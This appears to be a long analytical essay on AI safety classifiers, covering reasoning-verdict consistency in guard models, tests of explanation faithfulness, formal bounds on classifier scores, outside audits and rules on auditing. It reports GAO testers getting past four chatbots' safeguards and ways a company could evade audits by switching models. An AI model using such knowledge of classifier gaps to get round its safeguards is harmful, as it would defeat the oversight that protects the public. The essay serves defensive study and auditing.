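*THINKGUARD* (Wen, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes a guard that also gives its label before its critique, so that users who need only the label don't have to wait. Training on critiques still seems to have improved the labels. The guard's average F1 across four benchmarks was 0.748, compared with 0.723 for the same base model trained on labels alone. Training on critiques can therefore affect a classifier's boundary, even though each critique comes too late to cause the label it accompanies.

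gpt-oss-safeguard produces its reasoning before its verdict, so the reasoning can influence the verdict, though it may not. *ConsisGuard* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) studies guards whose reasoning and verdict disagree. A guard may identify a request as harmful in its reasoning and then pass it, or explain why a request is harmless and then flag it.

They had a language model score each output for whether the reasoning applied the policy correctly ($S_{\text{pg}}$) and whether the verdict followed from the reasoning ($S_{\text{de}}$). A weighted average of the two gives a consistency score out of 10:

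$$S_{\text{pec}} = \lambda S_{\text{pg}} + (1-\lambda) S_{\text{de}}$$

Groups of outputs with lower consistency also had a lower F1.

Wang and colleagues then trained guards to be more consistent. DeepSeek-R1, a larger model, wrote reasons for labelled examples, and the researchers kept only the reasons with high scores. They also identified two groups of attention heads, small components inside the guard: those that matter most for writing reasons and those that matter most for choosing verdicts. A penalty during training kept the activity of both groups close to a pattern taken from consistent examples. For the guard with 7 billion weights, the consistency score on prompts rose from 8.02 to 9.39, and the average F1 rose from 0.699 to 0.816. Training without the penalty produced most of this gain, with a consistency score of 9.11 and an F1 of 0.811.

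Small differences in these scores probably don't mean much, since a second comparison in the same paper gives the untrained guard a consistency of 8.39 instead of 8.02. In that comparison, a standard method that trains on pairs of better and worse outputs reached 9.65, above ConsisGuard's 9.36, though with a slightly lower F1. A high average can also hide contradictions. If consistent outputs all scored 10 and contradictory ones scored 2, an average of 9.39 would mean that about one output in 13 contradicted itself.

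High consistency also doesn't show that the reasons determine the verdict. DeepSeek-R1 was given the correct verdict before writing each reason, so the guard learned from justifications written after the fact. A guard that chose its verdict first and then wrote a matching reason would be perfectly consistent. Inconsistency is more informative, because if the guard's reasoning classifies a request as harmful but its verdict is to allow it, the reasoning didn't determine the verdict. The company could send that exchange to a human reviewer.

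Wu and colleagues tested whether explanations point to the right text. They had four reasoning models respond to 1,993 prompts in English and Chinese, which produced 5,000 usable sets of prompt, reasoning and answer. Three larger models labelled each part as safe or unsafe and quoted the words that supported the label. The researchers kept a quotation only if it came from a model that agreed with the majority and appeared word for word in the text. Human annotators handled cases where no valid quotation was left.

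Only three of the guard families they tested explain their verdicts: YuFeng-XGuard, gpt-oss-safeguard and Octopus, also from Alibaba. The measure was the overlap between the words of the explanation and the words of the quoted evidence:

$$\text{overlap} = \frac{2 \times \text{shared words}}{\text{words in explanation} + \text{words in evidence}}$$

Every score was below 15%. The larger YuFeng-XGuard did best, with 14.9% on the reasoning texts, and gpt-oss-safeguard scored between 9.9% and 12.6%. Their verdicts were far better. The larger YuFeng-XGuard had an F1 of 0.84 on the same texts.

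The measure is harsh, though. If the evidence is ten words long, a 60-word explanation that includes all ten scores only 29%, and a good paraphrase may score close to zero. The benchmark also compares explanations with what the labelling models considered evidence, which may differ from what influenced the guard. A guard that flagged a prompt for a bad reason and described that reason accurately would get a low score.

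Naming the kind of harm is a simpler form of explanation, and some guards do it badly. The larger version of PolyGuard, a multilingual guard, had the highest F1 on prompts of the 18 guards, at 0.91. Its F1 for naming the category was only 0.17, compared with 0.62 for gpt-oss-safeguard, possibly because the benchmark's categories were new to it. Even so, the accuracy of its verdicts is little evidence that its stated categories are right.

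### Changing the input to test an explanation

An inspector can test more directly what a verdict depends on by changing the input and running the classifier again. LEG marks the words it treats as unsafe, using a second output that shares most of its weights with the verdict. Its developers masked the words marked most confidently. On one dataset, the F1 of the version with 86 million weights fell from 0.865 to 0.667 with one word masked and to 0.404 with three. On another, masking three words reduced F1 from 0.871 to 0.770, so most verdicts there must have depended on more than the marked words.

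This is good evidence that the marked words matter, but it probably exaggerates how much they matter. Masking any words may lower the F1 score somewhat, so a comparison with masking randomly chosen words would help. Masking the most harmful word can also make a prompt harmless, in which case the classifier is correct to pass it.

A company could use the same method to answer the programmer with the C library. If the request scored 0.82 and masking "memory errors" reduced the score to 0.35, the company could tell the programmer that this phrase had mattered most. It still wouldn't know what in the training data had made the classifier sensitive to the phrase.

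In *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction*, Islam, Alam and Surdeanu (2026) changed the internal activity of their guard, LR-GUARD, instead. LR-GUARD doesn't write out its reasoning before the verdict. Its input has 32 extra positions: 8 for a harmless interpretation of the prompt, 8 for a harmful one and 16 for weighing them against each other. They replaced the activity at those positions with activity from another prompt and found that it influences the verdict. The guard's confidence in the correct verdict generally fell when the other prompt had the opposite label and rose on average when it had the same label.

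LR-GUARD's readable explanation is much weaker evidence. A separate component writes it on request, after the verdict, and the verdict never depends on it. That component learned to reproduce the reasoning of an older guard, which also taught LR-GUARD. The explanation is therefore close to what the older guard would have written, and may not reflect how LR-GUARD reached its verdict. Developers have a strong incentive to accept this limitation, because in one test the design cut the time per prompt from 9.8 seconds to 0.5.

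If a guard writes its reasoning before its verdict, an inspector could replace that reasoning with text that reaches the opposite conclusion and count how often the verdict changes. If it rarely changes, the reasoning has little effect on the verdict. Neither a consistency score nor word overlap measures that effect.

Inspectors can try the same experiments on a main model's refusals, but they need more runs and more judgement. However, explaining why training produced a particular verdict is about as hard for the classifier as for the main model.

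### What a formal guarantee covers

Tests and explanations deal with particular inputs, while a formal guarantee would be a mathematical proof that a classifier flags everything in some region. Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) present what they call the first formal safety analysis of guard classifiers in *Beyond Red-Teaming*.

They don't try to prove anything about sentences directly, because nobody has a mathematical definition of all toxic sentences. They start near the end of the classifier's computation. By that point, the classifier has turned the text into a list of $d$ numbers, $x$, and only one step remains:

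$$\text{score} = \sigma(w \cdot x + b)$$

The researchers ran 10,000 toxic texts through the classifier and drew a box around the resulting lists, with a lower limit $l_i$ and an upper limit $u_i$ for each number. (They first rotated the axes so that the box would fit tightly.) The lowest score anywhere in the box comes from taking the worst value of each number separately. That is the lower limit where the number's weight is positive and the upper limit where it is negative:

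$$z_{\min} = b + \sum_{w_i > 0} w_i l_i + \sum_{w_i < 0} w_i u_i$$

If $\sigma(z_{\min})$ is above the threshold, the classifier flags every point in the box. This proof is exact and takes very little computation.

In an invented example, the list has two numbers, with weights 2 and −1 and $b = 0$. Within the box, the first number ranges from 1 to 3 and the second from 0 to 4. The score is lowest at the corner (1, 4), where $z = 2 \times 1 - 4 = -2$ and the score is 0.12. With a threshold of 0.5, the box fails, even if no toxic text ever falls near that corner.

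Kezins and colleagues trained one classifier each from BERT and GPT-2, which are small, older language models, and a third from Llama-3.1-8B. They tested a single large box and several smaller ones, each at two thresholds, and in every test they found a point that the classifier would pass. This was true even of the Llama classifier, which had caught all 100 toxic texts in an ordinary test and wrongly flagged only three of 100 harmless ones.

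The failures are less surprising given that some of the toxic texts inside the boxes scored between 0.002 and 0.07, far below the thresholds. Any box that contains a text the classifier misses will fail, so for the single box, a list of missed texts would have given the same answer. GPT-2's single box also contained a large share of the harmless test examples, which the classifier should not flag.

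The second method fits bell-shaped distributions to the toxic texts and calculates the share that lies above the threshold. At the threshold with the best balance of errors, the share was 90% for GPT-2, 80% for Llama and 55% for BERT. A lower threshold, chosen to catch every toxic text in the ordinary test, raised the share to 98% for GPT-2 and 100% for BERT, but only 63% of BERT's flags were then correct. Llama's two thresholds were the same, so its share stayed at 80%.

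The accuracy of these shares depends on how well the distributions fit. The Llama classifier caught 100 out of 100 toxic texts, which it almost certainly would not have done if it missed 20% of such texts. The researchers had to use a simplified shape for Llama's distributions because the full version needs far more examples, and it probably fits badly.

Even a box that passed would provide only a limited guarantee, because the calculation covers the classifier's last step and not the layers that interpret the text. It can't show that a new toxic sentence will land inside the box, and Llama's single box contained only 23% of the toxic texts that the researchers had held back. The study covered only classifiers trained to detect toxicity, not those for weapons or cybersecurity, and it didn't test any company's production system. No one can turn a failing point back into a sentence, so a developer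 wouldn't learn what kind of request the classifier would miss.

A classifier is still a better candidate for this kind of proof than a main model, because the method needs a single score that comes from one simple final step. Probes produce such a score, as do guards that choose between the words "safe" and "unsafe". A refusal in the main model's own words is spread over many tokens, so it has no single score. But nobody can yet verify, for either a classifier or a main model, that the learned rule matches the written policy on every input.

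## What an outside auditor can establish

Most of the checks described so far are ones that companies run on their own systems. Under the fifth premise, an outsider can run them too. How far that holds depends mainly on what the company lets the outsider use.

### Four levels of access

| Access | What an auditor can establish | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only | How often the whole system blocks or answers, on the day of the test | Which component acted, if the response doesn't identify it |
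| Queries with classifier scores | Error rates at any threshold, and how close each verdict was | What the main model would have done alone |
| The system with and without the classifier | How much protection each component adds | Whether the developer trained on the test examples |
| Weights, written policy and training data | Contamination, thin spots in the training data, re-runs of old decisions | Why training put the boundary where it did, and whether users get the same weights |

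Anyone with an account can send queries. In spring 2026, investigators from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, covertly tested Claude, Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026) reports that the investigators got past the safeguards on all four and obtained usable information from each in under 12 hours. Anthropic objected that the tests captured one point in time, had too few trials for statistical significance and did not support comparisons between platforms. GAO agreed. Such results show that a failure is possible, but not how common it is or which component was at fault.

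One advantage of covert testing over every deeper kind of access is that the company can't treat the auditor's requests specially, because it doesn't know which ones they are.

Customers often have too little access to check a company's published figures. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula, found that outsiders could not reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results in the system card. Some depended on Anthropic's internal testing software, very large amounts of computing power or settings that the public interface doesn't offer. Simula adds that this is common among the leading developers.

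An auditor learns more from each query if the classifier returns scores as well as verdicts. Suppose an auditor sends 1,000 harmful requests and the classifier flags 950. From the verdicts alone, the auditor can estimate that recall is about 95% at the current threshold. The auditor might also see from the scores that 200 of the 950 were barely above the threshold, so raising it slightly would cut recall to 75%. If the company later moves the threshold without retraining the classifier, the auditor can calculate the new recall on those requests from the saved scores.

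To find out what the classifier adds, the auditor has to run the main model without it. Say the main model alone gives a harmful answer to 300 of the same 1,000 requests, and the complete system gives 20. The classifier flagged 950 requests but prevented only 280 harmful answers. The auditor can also check whether the two components fail on the same requests:

$$P(\text{harmful answer}) = P(\text{classifier misses}) \times P(\text{model answers harmfully} \mid \text{classifier misses})$$

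The classifier missed 5% of the requests, and the main model gave harmful answers to 40% of those, so the combined failure rate was $0.05 \times 0.40 = 0.02$. The main model gave harmful answers to only 30% of requests overall. Someone who measured the two failure rates separately and multiplied them would have predicted 15 harmful answers per 1,000 requests instead of 20.

Testing one component at a time is also simpler. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford University, says that widening an evaluation from a model to a whole system introduces many more sources of variance. An auditor can narrow the evaluation to a separate classifier, but then learns less about what users receive.

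An auditor who also has the weights, policy and training data can keep test examples private, check for contamination, and count the training examples for each policy category. A company can share a text classifier without sharing the main model, whose weights are usually among its most valuable secrets. Giving an auditor the same access to trained-in safety means sharing the main model too, and in practice so does giving that access to a probe. Anyone who obtains a classifier's weights can search for its mistakes for as long as they like, so a leak from the auditor would help attackers.

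### What two government institutes received

The best-documented case of outside access to a commercial classifier is Anthropic's work with the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), Anthropic reports giving both bodies several successive versions of its classifiers, some before release. It also gave them models ranging from unprotected to fully protected, direct access to classifier scores, and documents on the safeguards' design, known weaknesses and detailed content rules.

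The testers had far more access than a customer gets, but not full access, because Anthropic's list of what it shared includes neither the classifiers' weights nor their training data. The testers found several kinds of weakness. Anthropic fixed some of them individually and restructured its safeguards to deal with another.

AISI has confirmed its side of this in *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, which mentions non-public tools and details of safeguards and describes similar work with OpenAI.

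The institutes were looking for weaknesses, not measuring error rates. A tester who uses the scores to refine each attempt learns how hard it is to find a failure. Measuring recall requires a sample of harmful requests chosen without regard to how likely they are to get through. Anthropic reported neither recall nor a false positive rate from this testing.

Anthropic also concluded that sustained collaboration finds more complex weaknesses than single evaluations, and it was in daily contact with the testers at critical times. Working that closely probably improves the testing, but it would be awkward for an auditor who later had to judge the company.

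### A verdict that reached the public through the company

CAISI tested Fable 5's old and new safeguards in June 2026. Anthropic reported that the centre's researchers agreed both were "extraordinarily strong", but CAISI doesn't appear to have published a statement of its own.

CAISI may not have been free to publish. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises a Wall Street Journal report that Trump administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while a new executive order came into effect. The Journal expected CAISI to continue testing internally. On 26 June, four days before Anthropic announced the verdict, US senator Budd (2026) wrote to two White House officials asking them to let CAISI publish its research where possible.

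The public has a two-word conclusion and none of the evidence behind it. Outsiders can't tell how many requests CAISI sent, whether it saw scores, or what it would have counted as weak. The conclusion is probably an honest summary, since the government lifted its export controls at the same time and would have been unlikely to do so after a bad result. But it covers both the old and new safeguards, and the government had imposed those controls less than three weeks earlier because of a way around the old safeguards. A recall figure would have shown how much the new classifier helped.

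CAISI's position has since weakened. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported in November that the centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), had stopped publishing its research and had no permanent leader. Two former officials said that its officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its UK counterpart's. The centre still helps to write guidance. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* (2026) reports that in October the centre and two other agencies published advice on incidents involving AI agents, and that the advice recommends using independent external auditors.

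The terms of federal testing were not public either. In a September coalition letter, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) urged President Trump to publish the voluntary framework under which the government would review frontier models.

AISI has a larger budget and has continued to publish findings, but companies can decline to give it access. TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* relays a Financial Times report that Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 in September without first giving AISI access, although comparable US organisations had access. Anthropic had not publicly explained the decision. In ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, a UK government spokesperson said AISI was still working closely with Anthropic and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

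Mythos 5.1 is Fable 5.1 with fewer safeguards, so it is close to the baseline an auditor would need to measure what Fable 5.1's classifiers add. Neither outlet says whether AISI tested Fable 5.1 itself.

### Switching models after the audit

Even an auditor with good access learns only about the model it tested, and the company can install a different one the next day. *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2024) treats this as a game, using a framework that Yan and Zhang introduced in 2022.

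The company first tells the auditor what type of model it uses. It then answers the auditor's queries with a model $h$. After the audit, it may switch to any other model $h'$ of that type, provided that $h'$ gives the same answers as $h$ on the set $S$ of inputs that the auditor sent. (Otherwise the auditor could send them again and notice the change.) If $\mathcal{H}$ stands for all models of the declared type, the models still consistent with the audit are

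$$\mathcal{H}(h,S) = \{\, h' \in \mathcal{H} : h'(x) = h(x) \text{ for every } x \in S \,\}$$

The researchers study whether a model treats two groups equally. For example, an auditor might check whether a safety classifier flags harmless requests as often in Polish as in English. Let $\mu$ be the share of harmless English requests that it flags minus the share of harmless Polish ones. The auditor wants to know the largest possible difference in $\mu$ between two models in the consistent set, because the company could change $\mu$ by up to that much without contradicting the audit.

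Suppose only six requests are possible, three in English and three in Polish. The auditor sends one in each language, and the classifier passes both. If the classifier can learn any pattern of verdicts, it could flag or pass each of the other four requests, so $2^4 = 16$ classifiers are consistent with the audit. One of them flags both remaining English requests and neither Polish one, so $\mu = 2/3$. Another does the opposite, so $\mu = -2/3$. The audit has therefore reduced the gap between the highest and lowest possible values of $\mu$ from 2 to 4/3.

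For models that can fit any pattern, Godinot and colleagues prove that the gap is always

$$2 - \big(\text{share of group 1 audited} + \text{share of group 2 audited}\big)$$

In the example this is $2 - (1/3 + 1/3) = 4/3$. The formula depends only on how many requests the auditor sends from each group. When every pattern is possible, a verdict on one request gives no information about the others, so a random sample from each group does as well as the best strategy that sends the same number from each, even one that chooses each request based on earlier answers.

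Auditing a tenth of the requests in each language still works badly, leaving a gap of 1.8. The same reasoning applies to recall. If the auditor has tested $n$ of the $N$ possible harmful requests, the next classifier could catch or miss any of the others, so its recall can lie anywhere in a range of width $1 - n/N$. With 3,000 tests and a million possible requests, that range is 99.7 percentage points wide.

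Knowing the type of model helps an auditor only if models of that type are limited in which answers they can fit. Godinot and colleagues analysed an artificial model that can memorise labels for some inputs and returns 0 for all others. With 1,000 possible inputs and room to memorise 500, even the best choice of 300 test inputs left a gap of about 1. They also proved that no auditing strategy beats random sampling for models that can fit any answers on the audited inputs while staying accurate elsewhere, as many large models can.

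The experiments used four families of simpler models, such as linear models and decision trees, on three datasets about people. The more patterns a model could fit, the more a company could change after the audit. Choosing the settings that left the most room for change usually lowered accuracy by less than 1%. But the settings an honest company would pick for accuracy mostly left little room.

None of these were language models. A separate classifier with billions of weights can fit far more patterns than a decision tree, so the pessimistic result probably applies to it, and at least as much to a main model. In this respect, the classifier is no easier to audit than the main model.

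Ordinary testing is still useful, though, because the theorem describes the worst a company could do. A random sample still gives a good estimate of the error rates of the version that was running, and the 3/n rule holds for that version. An auditor can't use queries alone to extend the estimate to whatever the company runs next.

### Different answers for the auditor

A company could also cheat during the audit, by answering the auditor from one model and its users from another. Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025), in *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge*, point out that auditors usually have to give notice, which makes this easier. They cite criticism of a study of Facebook's recommendation algorithm, after others found that the algorithm had behaved differently before and during the study. (That need not have been deliberate.)

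An auditor provably can't rely on labelled data that the company knows about, because the company can always work out a set of answers that looks both fair and plausible. Private labelled data gives the auditor a chance to detect manipulation. For example, if a company temporarily raises its classifier's threshold so that it appears to flag few ordinary users, the false positive rate falls, but so does recall on the auditor's private harmful examples. However, the auditor has to allow some margin for honest mistakes, and manipulation within that margin will go unnoticed.

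A simpler check is to send the same kinds of request through ordinary accounts, as GAO did, and compare the results with those from official access. If the classifier flags 5% of 1,000 harmless requests from the auditor's account and 9% of 1,000 similar ones from ordinary accounts, the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance.

### How long an audit result lasts

Improvements made in good faith also make audits out of date. The version of Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards that AISI tested was in public use for only about three days, and Anthropic had updated Fable's safeguards at least four times by mid-November. But Fable 5's weights stayed the same all summer, so a June audit of its trained-in refusals would still have been accurate in August. The fourth premise, that classifiers are easy to update, therefore counts against the fifth.

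The simplest remedy is for the company to tell the auditor whenever it changes the classifier, the policy, the threshold, or a main model that a probe reads. If anything other than the threshold has changed, the auditor then has to test again, preferably on the old examples as well as some new ones.

Anthropic has promised part of this to the US government. When it finds a serious way around its safeguards, it will share the new safeguards it builds in response so that officials can test them. It has also promised early access to the safeguards on models that substantially advance certain capabilities. Neither promise clearly covers updates that loosen a classifier on an existing model, like the August biology update, for which an outside check on recall would be most useful.

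Notice works only if the company gives it honestly. A cryptographic commitment makes it harder to lie about which weights the auditor examined. At the time of the audit, the company publishes

$$c = \text{Hash}(W, r)$$

where $W$ is the classifier's weights and $r$ is a secret random number that stops outsiders from confirming a guess about $W$. The company can't later produce different weights that match $c$. If it really does use the committed weights, the set of consistent models shrinks to one and the gap in the theorem falls to zero, so ordinary sampling is enough.

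The company could attach a zero-knowledge proof to a verdict, which lets anyone verify that the score came from the weights behind $c$ without seeing the weights. Godinot and colleagues consider certificates of this general kind promising because they are easy to check and the company does the work of producing them. The example they cite certifies that decision trees were trained fairly. For large neural networks, producing a proof takes far more computing power than running the model, so a small classifier is a much more realistic candidate than a main model. A company could also reduce the computation by proving only a random sample of verdicts that the auditor picks afterwards.

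Attested hardware is less expensive to run. A suitable chip computes a hash of the program and weights as they load, then signs it with a key that the manufacturer built in. The auditor compares that hash with the one from the audit. The auditor has to trust the chip and its maker. The signed hash also shows only what ran on a particular machine, so a company could send some requests elsewhere undetected unless every response carried a signed receipt. For a classifier system with a probe, the hash would have to cover the main model too.

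### What rules require of classifiers

Existing rules mostly concern how AI companies manage severe risks, and they treat a classifier as one safeguard among many. The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI lists filtering a model's inputs and outputs, and training it to refuse, as examples of safety measures. It also calls for independent outside evaluation of models that pose systemic risks, with some exceptions.

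The White House accord that six AI companies signed in September 2026 goes further on outside checks but creates no legal duty (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). According to the accord's wording, quoted in the Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), each company will work with an outside auditor or evaluator to assess whether "the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended". Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord does not set up a common auditor or a single testing method.

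A safety classifier is presumably one of the controls, but the company decides what "as intended" means. For example, the classifier was operating as intended when Fable 5 launched, even though almost every biology question triggered it.

Illinois is the only US state that requires an independent audit. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) applies this requirement from 2028 to frontier model developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that the act otherwise broadly follows California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act.

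Each year, such a developer must hire an auditor in which it has no financial interest, and may not make payment depend on the result. The auditor gets access to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, but the developer can require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and can restrict note-taking and copying. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

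These are reasonable conditions, and an auditor could use them to ask for a classifier's scores, thresholds and version history. The Act requires each developer to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including how it applies "mitigations" and reviews whether they are adequate. The auditor has to judge only whether the developer has complied with these requirements, including the duty to follow its own framework. If the developer has committed to a minimum recall and a new test after every update, the auditor has to check both. But the auditor could approve the developer's compliance without measuring any error rates if the framework commits it only to using appropriate safeguards.

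The Act may also treat a safety rule differently depending on whether it is trained into the main model's weights or placed in a separate classifier. A developer has to publish a new transparency report when it releases a frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of one. A frontier model is a broadly capable model trained with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations, so a small separate classifier doesn't qualify. Retraining the main model to refuse fewer requests could therefore require a report, while replacing the classifier to the same effect might not. The Act lets each developer describe in its framework when a modification is substantial, so a company could choose to count classifier changes, and a regulator might press it to. If classifier changes don't count, moving a rule into a classifier makes the rule easier to test, but changes to it would not require a new public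 report.

The yearly auditor would then be the first outsider to see some of those changes, possibly after the company had replaced the classifier again. The auditor could judge the earlier versions only if the company had kept them. The Act requires the company to keep the unredacted audit report for as long as a frontier model is in service and for five years afterward, but its audit provisions don't require the company to keep old classifiers.
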